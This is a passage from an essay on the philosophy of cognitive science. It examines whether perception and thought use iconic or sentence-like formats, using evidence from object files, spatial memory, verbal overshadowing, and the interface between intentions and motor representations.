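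Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs reported a related effect in 1992. Two circles each display a letter, the letters disappear, and the circles move. A letter then appears in one of the circles, and the participant says whether it is one of the two she saw. The correct answer doesn't depend on which circle the letter appears in, but people respond faster when it appears in the circle that displayed it before. The circles look the same and have changed places, so the advantage must depend on the object. Kahneman and colleagues explained it with "object files", temporary records that follow an object as it moves and collect information about it.

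Quilty-Dunn argues that the contents of these files cannot be iconic, because the advantage survives changes that would stop a stored picture from matching the new display. It persists when a letter switches between upper and lower case, and when "bread" returns as "BREAD". Gordon and Irwin (2000) found it even when the first display contained the word "apple" and the second a picture of an apple. Jordan and colleagues (2010) showed people pictures of, say, a telephone and a cat inside two objects, which then moved to opposite sides of the screen. Participants recognised a meow faster if it came from the side to which the cat's object had moved. They were silently repeating words during the task, which makes it unlikely that they had stored the word "cat" in verbal memory.

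An opponent could say that the word "apple" simply activates an associated picture of an apple. Gordon and Irwin tested the role of association in 1996 and found that reading "doctor" in one object made people quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word, whichever object "nurse" appeared in. Association therefore speeds up recognition across objects, whereas a word's identity is stored in a particular object's file.

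Other studies concern simpler properties. Fougnie and Alvarez (2011) found that people can remember the colour of a triangle and forget its orientation, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues (2017) had participants remember arrays of coloured triangles, and found that more variety in colour or orientation impaired memory for that property but not for the other. If a single icon held both properties, one would expect people to store and lose them together. Some of the tracking evidence is weaker. Bahrami (2003) found that people often miss changes in the colour or shape of an object they are successfully tracking, but Quilty-Dunn acknowledges that they may have kept the old information and failed to compare it with the new.

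These results do not completely rule out icons. Vision might use separate picture-like layers for colour and orientation, as a printer uses separate plates for different inks, and one layer could fade at some point while the other remained. Quilty-Dunn sees no independent reason to think that analog representations combine in this way. The word-to-picture result is stronger evidence against icons, since a layer that represented "apple" for both the word and the fruit would not be much like a picture.

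Block's main reply is that the preview experiments reveal only what is in visual working memory, after perception has finished. Quilty-Dunn answers that psychologists introduced object files to explain how vision itself connects successive glimpses of an object, and that the viewer's beliefs do not affect the files. In an experiment by Mitroff and colleagues (2005), two objects moved in a way that could be seen as either bouncing off or passing through each other. Participants judged that the objects had passed through each other, but their response times showed that the files had followed the paths of a bounce. This is good evidence that object files depend on perceptual processes. It is less clear whether the information in the files already has its final format during perception.

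If Block is right, perception could still be wholly iconic, but working memory would use a different format. Monism therefore faces a problem on either interpretation. In a chapter on feature binding, Quilty-Dunn accepts that perception can bind features by attributing several properties to the same object, but argues that it also binds them through icons, beyond the limits of attention and object files.

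### Tracking without an inner "this"

Rubner and Vernazzani's explanation of tracking challenges part of this case. It requires only that some property used for tracking carries over from one moment to the next. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani support it with evidence that vision uses different properties in different circumstances. An object's path is often important, but colour and shape can also affect tracking, and infants rely on them when position and movement do not separate the objects. So tracking an object through a change of colour does not prove that vision follows it by something other than its properties.

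The proposal predicts that tracking will fail if all the properties vision is using change at once. This almost never happens outside a laboratory, which would explain why tracking is so reliable. To test the prediction, researchers would have to establish independently which properties vision is using. Otherwise they could attribute any successful tracking to a property they had overlooked.

Even if the proposal is correct, much of Quilty-Dunn's argument still holds. The proposal is directed against an inner counterpart of the word "this", which he says he does not need. He needs only the claim that a record of an object can outlast the record of its colour or shape. The proposal itself treats the tracked properties as a set in which some can change while others remain, and this would be easy to understand if vision had separate vehicles for them. It also concerns how vision recognises an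 object as the same one, so it does not explain why the word "apple" speeds up responses to a picture of an apple in the same object. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani accept that the case for language-like object representations doesn't rest entirely on an inner "this".

### One location, two coordinate systems

Formats can also differ on a finer scale. Cartesian coordinates give the position of a dot on a page as a horizontal distance *x* and a vertical distance *y*, while polar coordinates give it as a distance *r* from a fixed point and an angle θ. The two are informationally equivalent, since x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. In *The Shape of Space*, Yousif and Keil (2021) ran six experiments to find out which system people use. Participants saw a group of shapes at the top of a screen and dragged one or more missing shapes into the matching positions below. The task is hard to do perfectly, and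 the researchers analysed the pattern of mistakes.

Mistakes can reveal the coordinates because the two systems predict different correlations. Suppose that a participant stores *r* and θ and makes small, independent errors in each, with standard deviations σᵣ and σ_θ (the angle being in radians). Both errors affect the shape's horizontal position and its vertical position, so her errors in *x* and *y* are related:

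Cov(δx, δy) ≈ sin θ cos θ (σᵣ² − r²σ_θ²)

Suppose she stores distance and angle, with typical errors of 1 cm and 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). For a shape 10 cm away at 45 degrees, the correlation between the horizontal and vertical errors is then 0.6. If she stored *x* and *y*, those errors would be independent, and her errors in distance and angle would generally be correlated. The test cannot distinguish the two systems for some positions, such as directly above or beside the fixed point, where sin θ cos θ is zero and the correlation disappears.

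Yousif and Keil found evidence in participants' errors that they used polar coordinates, although they could also use other systems. Errors in distance were independent of errors in angle, as the polar hypothesis predicts. But the errors might have arisen when participants moved the shape, rather than in memory or perception, since a hand movement also has a direction and a length.

Garro Rivero (2025), in *Why are Visuo-spatial Representations Sometimes Weird?*, uses the same data to argue for a hybrid format, in which the mind pairs two separate components, as written polar coordinates do, but each component is analog. The errors were centred on the correct distance and angle, as one would expect from analog quantities. He imagines someone who counts goals by pouring a cup of water into a bucket for each one. If each cup holds between 180 and 220 millilitres, a bucket with 1,980 millilitres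 could mean 9, 10 or 11 goals, but not 40. Noise in a string of digits, like the smudge on the odometer reading, need not leave the value close to the correct one. The argument is suggestive, but a digital system that rounded its numbers would also produce errors close to the right value.

Yousif (2022), in *Redundancy and Reducibility in the Formats of Spatial Representations*, discusses the possibility that people hold the same location in Cartesian and polar coordinates at once, and argues that this apparent redundancy may support flexible spatial behaviour. Memory for locations inside shapes provides some related evidence. *Mapping visual spatial prototypes*, which used rotated squares and rectangles, reports that people flexibly use several frames of reference, including ones that depend on the shape's own axes. But a frame of reference specifies what a location is relative to, so two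 frames can differ in content without differing in format.

People could use both coordinate systems flexibly without storing a location twice. They might store it in polar coordinates and convert it when a task calls for horizontal and vertical distances, or they might choose one system at the start to suit the task. Conversion should be detectable, because errors in the stored distance and angle would produce correlated errors in *x* and *y*. An experimenter could rule out an early choice by having people memorise a location before telling them which kind of question they will face. If their errors were then independent in whichever coordinates the question required, storage in both systems would be the most natural explanation.

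## What translation between formats involves and what it loses

Translation takes a representation in one format and produces one in another format with the same or nearly the same content. Suppose five villages lie on a straight road from west to east: Alder at kilometre 0, Birch at 3, Cedar at 4, Dale at 9 and Elm at 10. A traveller has a strip map with a labelled mark for each village, and she wants to describe it to a friend over the phone. She compares each pair of marks and reads out a sentence about it, such as "Birch is east of Alder". Five villages make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, so she reads out ten sentences.

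A representation in one format can also cause one in another without any translation. If the traveller once had a picnic in Cedar with her sister, the map might make her think "I should phone my sister". That thought may well be sentence-like, but its content doesn't depend on where the marks are. In translation, the content of the output varies correspondingly with the content of the input, across many inputs. One can test for this by changing the map. If someone redraws Cedar at kilometre 11, the traveller should now say that Cedar is east of Dale and east of Elm, and her other eight sentences should stay the same, but she would think of phoning her sister with either map.

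Copying stays within one format. Redrawing the strip map at half the size produces another map, and replacing "Birch is east of Alder" with "Alder is west of Birch" produces another sentence. Translating the ten sentences into French also counts as copying here, because French and English are both sentential. Copying can lose content too, as when a bad photocopier merges Birch and Cedar into one blot. The distinction between copying and translation is only as sharp as the distinction between formats. Converting Cartesian coordinates to polar ones is translation if the two count as different formats, but copying if both count simply as strings of numbers.

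### From the map to sentences

The friend can use the ten sentences to put five marks in the right order, but she cannot space them correctly, because villages at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would fit the sentences just as well. If villages can only stand at whole kilometres from 0 to 11, there are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 95,040 ways to place the five of them, and 792 of these fit what she has heard. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the map and the sentences are not informationally equivalent. If f is the translation from maps to order sentences and g is the friend's method of drawing a map from them, then for a set of sentences s and a map m:

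f(g(s)) = s, but in general g(f(m)) ≠ m

If she draws a map from the sentences and then turns that map back into sentences, she gets the same sentences, because any map she draws has the villages in the stated order. But if she turns the original map into sentences and then draws a new map from them, it will match the original only by luck.

As with the pharmacy on Harbour Street, a move takes fewer corrections on the map than in the sentences. When Cedar moves from kilometre 4 to kilometre 11, the traveller has to change one mark on the map but two of the order sentences. If Cedar had moved only to kilometre 8, none of the ten order sentences would have changed, so the friend would never learn of the move. The traveller could prevent this by adding ten sentences about distances, such as "Cedar is 1 kilometre from Birch". But then the move to kilometre 11 would also change all four distance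 sentences that mention Cedar: its distance from Alder goes from 4 to 11, from Birch from 1 to 8, from Dale from 5 to 2 and from Elm from 6 to 1.

Distances without the order also leave out some information. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) discusses a claim by the psychologists Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz that a map of cities and a chart of the distances between them contain identical information. He notes that one cannot recover north and south from the chart. On the villages' road, the ten distances fit both the true map and its mirror image, which has Elm at kilometre 0 and Alder at 10. A single sentence about the villages' order removes the ambiguity.

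Kosslyn and Pomerantz also thought that a map is better than the chart for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line. Anderson replied that one can also use the chart, by checking whether two of the distances add up to the third. Alder is 3 kilometres from Birch, Birch is 1 from Cedar and Alder is 4 from Cedar, so Birch must lie on the line between the other two. Content that seems lost in translation may therefore still be there, but extracting it takes a different process.

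Losing detail can be the purpose of a translation. In *Sensation and Perception* (1981), Dretske counts a signal as carrying a fact in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the thing in question, and in analog form if it does. This use of "analog" differs from the one for formats in which one quantity rises and falls with another. A photograph of a cup can show that there is coffee in it only by also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like, so it carries this fact in analog form. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the same fact in digital form. The strip map carries the fact that Cedar is east of Birch in analog form, because it shows Cedar 1 kilometre to the east.

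Dretske illustrates the conversion with a speedometer that can register 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour, and so carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. An attached device plays one of four tones to tell a novice driver which gear to use. At 43 miles per hour it plays the third tone, which covers all speeds from 25 to 49 and carries log₂(100/25) = 2 bits. The tone groups together the speeds that call for third gear, and so loses the difference between 43 and 32. For Dretske, classifying things consists in discarding such differences. A buzzer that sounded only for a scene exactly like one particular picture would keep all the picture's information and classify nothing. By the same measure, if all placements are equally likely, the ten order sentences carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9, of the map's 16.5 bits.

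Sentences do not always lose information. Dretske accepts that an enormously complex sentence could express everything in a picture, and he stresses that his tones are not sentences and the speedometer's pointer is not a picture. The loss comes from selecting only some of the content, which any sentence of ordinary length has to do. What a mind selects can change with learning. A child who does not yet recognise daffodils may see them more sharply than her short-sighted teacher. In Dretske's view, the child needs no further information about the flowers, only a new way of coding the information she already receives.

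### From sentences to a map

The problem with translating in the other direction, from sentences to a map, is having to add detail. The ten order sentences contain no distances, but the friend has to put the marks somewhere. If she spaces them 1 kilometre apart and later reads off her map that Dale is 1 kilometre from Cedar, she will believe something false that the traveller never told her, since the distance is 5 kilometres.

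In *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, Stenning and Oberlander (1992) define specificity as the extent to which a system of representation forces its users to specify certain kinds of information. They credit the idea to the philosopher George Berkeley, who noted that a drawn triangle has to be irregular, isosceles or equilateral, while the word "triangle" covers all three. In the strictest systems, each diagram fits exactly one way things could be.

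Suppose the phone line is bad, and the friend hears the order of the other four villages but only that Cedar is somewhere east of Birch. Cedar could then be between Birch and Dale, between Dale and Elm, or beyond Elm. She can write down what she knows in one sentence, but to show it on a strict map she has to draw three versions or guess.

Mapmakers avoid some of this with conventions. The friend could write "not to scale" in the corner, or draw a bracket along the stretch of road where Cedar might be. Either would let one map fit several situations. Stenning and Oberlander call such systems limited in their abstraction, because some sets of possibilities may not be expressible in a single diagram. A bracket can show that Cedar is east of Birch, but not that Cedar is east of Elm only if Dale is closer to Birch than to Elm. They think nearly all the diagrams people use are limited in this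 way.

Stenning and Oberlander's main example is Euler's circles, which logic teachers use to draw statements about classes. Assuming that there are some As and some Bs, "All A are B" fits two drawings, one with the A circle inside the B circle and one where the circles coincide. "Some C are not B" fits three, since the circles can overlap, lie apart, or have B inside C. If each drawing must show one specific arrangement, combining the two statements means considering six pairs of drawings. In Stenning and Oberlander's version, one draws only the arrangement that allows the most kinds of individual and shades the regions that cannot be empty, so each statement has a single diagram. To combine the statements, one lays the two B circles on top of each other. The shaded part of C then lies outside the A circle, which gives the valid conclusion "Some C are not A".

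Having to specify details has an advantage. Stenning and Oberlander argue that diagrams are easy to process because they can express few abstractions, as long as the task does not require one they cannot express. The friend's map, drawn from incomplete directions, is therefore convenient for planning a journey, but it misleads her wherever she forgets which parts she made up.

### When the missing information is not in the source

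The friend could at least draw some map that fits the ten sentences. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, argues that some spatial descriptions cannot be converted into others without additional information. He distinguishes three frames of reference. An intrinsic description uses the parts of an object ("the bottle is in front of the chair", meaning at the chair's front). A relative description depends on someone's point of view ("the bottle is to the right of the chair"). An absolute description uses fixed bearings ("the bottle is north of the chair").

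All three descriptions can be true of the same bottle, but someone who knows only that it is at the chair's front cannot work out whether it is north of the chair, or whether it is to the right from where a particular person stood. Nor can one convert "right" to "north", or the reverse. Levinson allows conversion only from relative or absolute descriptions to intrinsic ones, and only if they also specify which way the chair is facing. The same problem can arise on the road. If the traveller says "Cedar is to the right of Birch", her friend cannot tell whether Cedar is east or west of Birch without knowing which side of the road the traveller is looking from.

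Levinson applies this to a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1690: would a blind man who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch recognise them by sight if he gained it? If frames of reference cannot be converted into one another and each sense uses only its own, information could not pass between the senses. But people easily describe or draw what they have felt with their fingers. Levinson therefore concludes that either all the senses share one frame or each can use several, at least at the more central levels of processing.

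The argument also bears on Levinson's experiments with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in Tenejapa, Mexico. Tzeltal has no expressions for "to the left of" or "to the right of" in the relative sense. Its speakers use words for "downhill" and "uphill" that mean roughly north and south, even on flat ground. In one task, participants saw three toy animals in a row, all heading the same way. After 45 seconds they turned around to another table, where they had to rebuild the row exactly as it was. Someone who remembered the animals as heading right would make them head right again, and someone who remembered them as heading north would now make them head left. On at least four trials out of five, 95% of Dutch participants kept the animals heading the same way relative to their own bodies, whereas 75% of the Tzeltal speakers kept the compass direction. Levinson explains this agreement between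 language and memory by proposing that people cannot easily convert a memory from one frame to another later, so they do best to store it in the frame they will need for speaking. *Reference frames in language and cognition* is about mismatches between populations in this respect, but it also reports that numerous studies have found such a link.

Two frames of reference can differ without differing in format, so this argument is strictly about content. It still limits translation, because no process can reliably supply content that is missing from both its input and everything else available to it. The limit is less severe for a mind that stores more than the description. A person who remembers that the animals were heading right, and that she was facing west at the time, can work out that they were heading north. Levinson reports that Tenejapans keep track of their bearings even when they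 cannot see their surroundings, so they may often have the information they need for the conversion.

### Describing a face and recognising it

Translating a memory into words may change the original memory. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who watched a video of a bank robbery and then described the robber in writing were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who did an unrelated writing task. They called this verbal overshadowing. The finding appeared in many textbooks, but the original samples were small and later studies tended to find smaller effects.

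Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the study in many laboratories with the original video and line-up. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and later saw eight faces, including the robber's. They could pick a face or answer that he was not present. In the first experiment, which 31 laboratories ran, participants wrote the description straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

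One of the laboratories noticed that this order was a mistake in the protocol. The organisers decided on a second experiment before analysing any results from the first. In the second, participants did the crossword, then wrote the description and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. Across 22 laboratories, describing the robber now lowered correct identifications by 16.3 percentage points (12.1 to 20.5), and the effect went in the same direction in every laboratory. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing.

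The description may interfere with the visual memory or partly replace it, because it leaves out most of what makes a face recognisable. A phrase like "dark hair and a square jaw" fits thousands of men. If the describers had permanently lost part of the visual memory, the effect would probably have been large in the first experiment too, so the weak effect after 20 minutes fits temporary interference better. But changing the order of the tasks changed both the delay between the video and the description and the delay between the description and the line-up, and Alogna and colleagues point out that their results cannot separate their effects.

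Participants' mistakes suggest another explanation. Among those who failed to pick out the robber, those who had listed capitals were more likely to choose an innocent person, by about 12 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Those who had described the robber more often answered that he was not present. Describing a face might therefore make people more cautious about choosing anyone, without damaging their memory of it. Researchers would also need line-ups without the robber to distinguish the two explanations, and the replication had none.

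### Does translation need a third code?

In *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain* (1973), Pylyshyn argued that people must have a code that is neither verbal nor pictorial. People can describe their mental pictures and can picture what they hear about, and he thought this required "some common format or interlingua" between the verbal and pictorial codes. Anderson, who quotes the passage, notes that he and Gordon Bower made a similar proposal the same year.

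Anderson now rejected the argument because it leads to a regress. If getting from code 1 to code 2 requires a code 3 in between, then getting from code 1 to code 3 should require a code 4 in between, and so on. The regress stops only if some pair of codes can be translated directly. But if one pair can be, the fact that pictures and words are different codes no longer shows that they need an intermediary.

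The alternative is that a process translates by taking one format as input and giving another as output. For example, a machine could have a sensor that moves along the traveller's strip map from west to east. Whenever the sensor reaches a mark, the machine prints one sentence for each village already passed. At Alder it prints nothing, at Birch it prints "Birch is east of Alder", at Cedar it prints two sentences, and by Elm it has printed all ten. The machine has to keep a list of the names it has passed, but these are already words, and it never produces a description of the road in a neutral code. It also doesn't have to represent the fact that the right-hand side of the map means east, because the engineers built it to work that way.

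Defenders of a third code could object that this translation is unusually easy because the map already has names on it. Describing a photograph of the road would first require recognising which patches of colour are villages, which probably takes several stages of processing, each with its own representations. The objection is fair, but representations used only to get from photographs to sentences are not yet a common format, which must also serve translation in other directions. Pylyshyn's argument in *Do We Need Images and Analogues?* also seems to help opponents of a third code. He argues that a representation has a structure only relative to the processes that construct and use it, so that "not (p and q)" and "not-p or not-q" can be identical for a program that proves theorems. If so, a map and a set of sentences might share their content because certain processes treat them alike, without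 any third representation.

Another argument for an abstract code is that people tend to remember what a sentence meant but not its wording, such as whether it was active or passive. Anderson suggests that people might instead remember a picture, such as one of a boy hitting a girl, or convert every sentence to the active form before storing it. They might also store the exact words but ignore differences in wording when asked, because they seldom matter. The finding is therefore compatible with an abstract code but doesn't require one. Anderson thought a careful analysis might still show that an intermediate code makes translation more efficient, though nobody had provided that analysis in 1978.

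### Direct translators and a hub

A simple count gives one reason to expect such an advantage. If every format has to exchange information with every other in both directions, *n* formats need a separate one-way translator for each ordered pair. With a hub, a shared representation through which they all communicate, each format needs only one translator into the hub and one out of it:

direct: n(n − 1)  hub: 2n

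Two formats, such as those of intentions and of the motor representations that guide movement, require two translators if each is translated directly into the other, and four if translation goes through a hub. With three formats, both arrangements require six. With four formats, the direct arrangement requires 12 translators and the hub eight, and with ten formats, the direct arrangement requires 90 and the hub 20. The hub also makes it easier to add a format. Going from four formats to five takes two new translators with a hub and eight without one.

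If one of the existing formats can act as the hub, only 2(n − 1) translators are needed, because that format does not have to be translated into itself. Four formats then need six translators, and the number is never higher than with direct translation between every pair. Sentence-like thought is an obvious candidate for the hub, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives concepts a similar linking role.

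However, information that goes through a hub needs two translations instead of one, which takes longer and gives errors two chances to occur. The hub can also pass on only what it can represent. Suppose the traveller wants to use her strip map to draw a picture of the road from above. A direct translator could place the houses of Cedar close to those of Birch and far from those of Dale. A hub that stored only sentences about the order of the villages would lose these distances, although both the map and the picture can show them. To avoid this, the hub would have to represent everything that any two of the formats have in common, including the spacing of villages and the shapes of faces, and a representation that rich might be hard to build and slow to use.

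The figures also depend on every format needing to communicate with every other. If sounds only need to guide speech, for example, many of the direct translators are unnecessary and the hub's advantage shrinks. A mind could also use a hub for occasional exchanges and direct translators for pairs of formats that exchange information constantly or urgently. The count therefore gives a reason to look for a hub in a mind with many formats that are all in frequent contact, but we still need evidence about which formats are in contact and what passes between them.

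## Intentions and motor representations: combining states in different formats

Philosophers have discussed the guidance of action more than any other case of two formats working together. A man notices that his tea is going cold and forms the intention to drink it. His hand secures the mug and brings it to his mouth just as his lips open. The lecture notes *The Interface Problem* use this example to show that two kinds of state can guide one action. The intention resembles a sentence, such as "I will drink the tea now". The states that prepare and monitor the movements of his arm and hand, which neuroscientists call motor representations, seem to have a different format. Yet it is no accident that both are directed at the same outcome. The interface problem is to explain how this match comes about.

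Intentions and motor representations do not always match. In anarchic hand syndrome, one of a patient's hands makes skilful, goal-directed movements that the patient does not intend and cannot stop. Healthy people make smaller errors of this kind. The notes quote a diner at a salad bar who was holding croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, and put the bill in his mouth.

### How the problem arises

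Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, gave the problem its name. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Some motor representations stand for the outcome of an action, such as grasping a mug, and not merely for movements of joints and muscles.
2. Such a representation can direct an action towards its outcome, as an intention can.
3. Intentions have a propositional format, which here means a sentential one, and motor representations do not.
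4. Two states can feature in the same process of inference or planning only if they share a format.
5. The outcomes that intentions and motor representations specify nevertheless often match, and not by accident.

Steps 3 and 4 imply that the man cannot simply reason from his intention to a motor representation of gripping the mug, so something else has to explain step 5. Butterfill and Sinigaglia infer from the difference in format that no single planning process can use both kinds of state. This inference depends on something like step 4, though they do not state it in this general form. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, report a similar view, widely held in the philosophy of action, that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions can be consistent with one another because they share a conceptual format.

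The evidence for step 1 comes from experiments that hold an outcome fixed and vary the movement, or the reverse. For example, the hand closes to grasp an object with ordinary pliers but opens to grasp it with reverse pliers. Some signs of motor processing, such as patterns of neural firing, correlate with the grasping rather than with the hand's opening or closing. Other experiments compare similar grasping movements made before eating an object and before putting it down, and again find a difference in motor processing. Butterfill and Sinigaglia add that the human hand has over 20 degrees of freedom, so predicting an action's effects joint by joint would take a lot of computation, and representing outcomes would simplify the task. This argument shows only that representing outcomes would be useful, but together with the experiments it makes step 1 plausible.

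For step 3, Butterfill and Sinigaglia rely on differences in performance, especially in imagination. When people imagine moving an object themselves, the time they need is closely related to the time the real movement would take. When people judge whether a rotated drawing shows a left or a right hand, they are less accurate if the hand's position would be awkward for a real body. A comparable task with rotated letters shows no such effect. The difference in content between hands and letters does not seem to explain this. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, see the same stimuli and can do both tasks, but they perform no differently on hands and letters. Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude that healthy people use a motor format for the hands and a visual one for the letters.

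Motor representations differ from visual ones. The argument that they also differ from intentions rests on a comparison between a former basketball player imagining a shot and someone who has only read about the game. The reader can suppose that his arms are three metres long, but the player, if she imagines the shot as though she were taking it, cannot escape the limits of her own body at will. The contents of intentions also seem to require a propositional format, since someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having settled which ones. Christensen (2020) weakens this last point in *The skill of translating thought into action*, objecting that propositional content does not require sentences, because systems of Venn diagrams can express as much as a logic with one-place predicates.

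### Why translation seemed unavailable

For Butterfill and Sinigaglia, two sets of outcomes match if bringing about one would normally cause or constitute the other, at least in part. Gripping and raising the mug would normally lead to drinking the tea, so the man's two states match even though their contents are not quite the same.

Intentions depend on deliberation as well as on what is in view. The man could see the same mug and decide to drink from it or to wash it up. Motor representations do not follow automatically from what is in view either. The sight of a mug therefore does not always trigger both an intention to drink and a motor representation of lifting, so it is not enough, as a common cause, to explain why the two match.

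It is also not enough for the intention to cause the right movement. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss a man who intends to kneel and propose marriage, but is so overcome with emotion on seeing his beloved that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention has caused the right movement, but he has not acted. On their view, the causal chain has bypassed the motor states that should have carried out the intention.

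The remaining option is a process that uses the intention's content to produce or check the motor representation. Butterfill and Sinigaglia compare this to hearing a route described in words and judging whether a line on a map shows the same route, which requires translation if one doesn't walk either route. They set this option aside because "nothing at all is known about this hypothetical translation", including how one might investigate it. They accept that this does not show that translation is impossible, only that nobody can yet use it to explain the match.

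Ignorance is a weak reason for avoiding a hypothesis. Christensen points out that it is an equally good reason for studying translation, and that researchers on motor control have usually assumed that translation gives the motor system its goals. He also distinguishes narrow translation, which produces approximately the same content, from broad translation, which produces appropriately related content. The traveller translated narrowly when she turned her strip map into sentences about the order of the villages. The intention to drink the tea does not specify how far the fingers should open, so the step from intention to grip is at most broad translation, and the motor system has to get the missing detail from another source, such as sight.

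### Pointing to a motor representation

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution is that an intention can refer to an action by way of a motor representation. Suppose a hiker has a map with a marked route and a note saying "Follow this route!" The map determines which route the note is about, so nobody has to put the map into words to make the two agree. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine several ways of holding a delicate structure with tweezers, find a good one and think "Do that!" The motor representation active in her imagination determines which type of action her thought is about.

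One could object that the surgeon is pointing to an imagined intention. Butterfill and Sinigaglia answer with a pair of cases in which someone imagines grasping an object with a tool and then imagines releasing it. The tool can be set up so that the bodily movements are nearly identical, and neither act of imagination need include an intention, so the motor representation is plausibly what distinguishes them. The surgeon also doesn't have to rehearse the action each time, since she can keep the concept once she has acquired it. She doesn't need the word "that" either, since an ordinary concept of grasping would do as long as a motor representation fixes what it refers to.

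Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, reports Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie's objection that, to defer to the right motor representation, a person must already have some grasp of which one is right. This seems to require the translation that Butterfill and Sinigaglia wanted to avoid. The objection is not decisive against the surgeon's case, because only one action is active in her imagination when she thinks "Do that!", so she can pick it out by attending to it, without describing it.

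It has more force when she uses the concept a week later. Deference settles what her intention is about, but it does not by itself activate the corresponding motor representation, just as a note in the hiker's pocket does not take the map out of her rucksack. Some process has to retrieve that representation. A fixed list pairing each concept with a stored motor representation would be enough for familiar actions, and one could reasonably decline to call this translation. But we would still have to explain how the list was formed, and it would not cover an action she had never performed or imagined.

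### Motor schemas as intermediaries

Mylopoulos and Pacherie's alternative, as Shepherd recounts it, puts a motor schema between the intention and the detailed motor representation. A motor schema is a more abstract representation that stores the general form of an action and leaves certain values open. The schema for grasping might leave open how wide the hand opens, the angle of the wrist and the speed of approach. People learn schemas from experience. An intention that leads to action contains an "executable" action concept, which a person can have only if she has the corresponding schema. When the man intends to grasp the mug, the concept activates the schema, and information about this particular mug fills in the values.

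Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe the link as a causal process that preserves content, and deny that it involves any mysterious translation. Shepherd argues that their account still requires translation at two points. First, the concept belongs to reasoning and the schema presumably has a motor format, so moving from one to the other crosses the gap that the account was supposed to close. Second, filling in the schema's open values requires information in a form that the motor system can use. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that attention selects this information, but Shepherd thinks this only redescribes the problem.

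Part of this charge can be answered. Vision can supply the width of the handle and its distance from the hand, so the intention does not have to contain them. But suppose the man's sister has told him the handle is loose, so he intends to hold the mug by the rim. The angle of his wrist now depends on something he learned from a sentence. Even if he only has to look at the rim and vision supplies the other details, some process has to connect the word "rim" to the right part of the mug, and that step from one format to another depends on content.

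Christensen adds that associations cannot account for fluent new actions, because an association can form only between representations that already exist. Someone who can apply 10 ways of gripping to 50 kinds of object can perform 500 combinations. Linking whole actions would require 500 associations, and she could not perform any combination she had not practised. Linking the parts would require only 60, but something would then have to combine the parts correctly on the motor side. A system that does this reliably for new cases is translating by Christensen's standard.

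In their 2019 model, Mylopoulos and Pacherie divide intentions into three levels. A distal intention sets a goal for later, such as attending a conference. A proximal intention anchors a plan in the present situation, and a motor intention controls the details of the movement. They say that forming a proximal intention involves integrating conceptual information from the plan with perceptual information and memory of what one's body can do. The levels make neighbouring states less different from each other, but this integration may itself require combining different formats.

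Some clinical evidence suggests that the route from words to movement can fail on its own. According to *The Interface Problem*, people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder of action that can follow brain damage, typically have the most difficulty when asked in words to perform a gesture. They have less difficulty imitating the gesture or responding to an object they can see, and may do best when using the object itself. This fits the idea that vision and touch can activate a schema directly while the link from concepts is broken. The evidence does not show whether the broken link was an association or a translator.

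### A partly shared format

Ferretti and Zipoli Caiani (2018), in *Solving the Interface Problem Without Translation*, argue that both of these solutions depend on translation, although their proponents claim otherwise. They instead deny that intentions and motor representations differ sharply in format. On their view, the motor system represents action concepts such as "grasp" in the same format as the outcomes of actions. Intentions contain these concepts, so part of the man's intention is already in a form that his motor system can use.

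If this is right, step 3 of the argument is false as it stands. Evidence for this view would have to show that the processes that control movement use the concept in the way they use other motor representations. Activity in motor areas when people think about actions is not enough, because a sentence-like concept that regularly triggered a motor representation would produce the same activity. Even a concept located in the motor system need not have a motor format.

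The word "partially" causes a further difficulty. The man may intend to drink his tea unless a visitor arrives first, and the parts of his intention expressed by "unless" and "first" are hardly motor representations. A later paper, *On the Interface Between Action Concepts and Intentions to Act* (Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti 2021), treats action concepts as symbolic items embedded in propositional intentions. A motor-format item then has to combine with the rest of a sentence-like structure. Either states in different formats can combine, in which case step 4 is false and the problem can be removed without a shared format, or there is a translation inside the intention. Christensen similarly says that the account tacitly gives up the ban on translation, which leaves it unclear why the two states must share a format.

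### Intentions with two formats

Shepherd is more open to translation. He thinks an intention can have contents in both a propositional format, which practical reasoning uses, and a motor format, which movement processes use directly. He supports this with experiments in which participants move a hidden hand towards a target on a screen while a cursor shows the hand's direction rotated by, say, 45 degrees.

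Let *a* be the direction in which a participant deliberately aims, *i* an adjustment that her motor system makes without her choosing it, and *c* the direction of the cursor, with the target at 0 degrees. All of them are angles, and the rotation subtracts 45:

c = a + i − 45

If she knows about the rotation and aims at 45 degrees, the cursor at first lands on the target, since 45 + 0 − 45 = 0. But her motor system seems to respond to the difference between where she aimed and where the cursor went:

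c − a = i − 45

This difference is −45 degrees even though she has hit the target, so the motor system keeps adjusting. When *i* reaches 10 degrees, the cursor misses by 10 degrees. She can correct this by aiming at 35 degrees.

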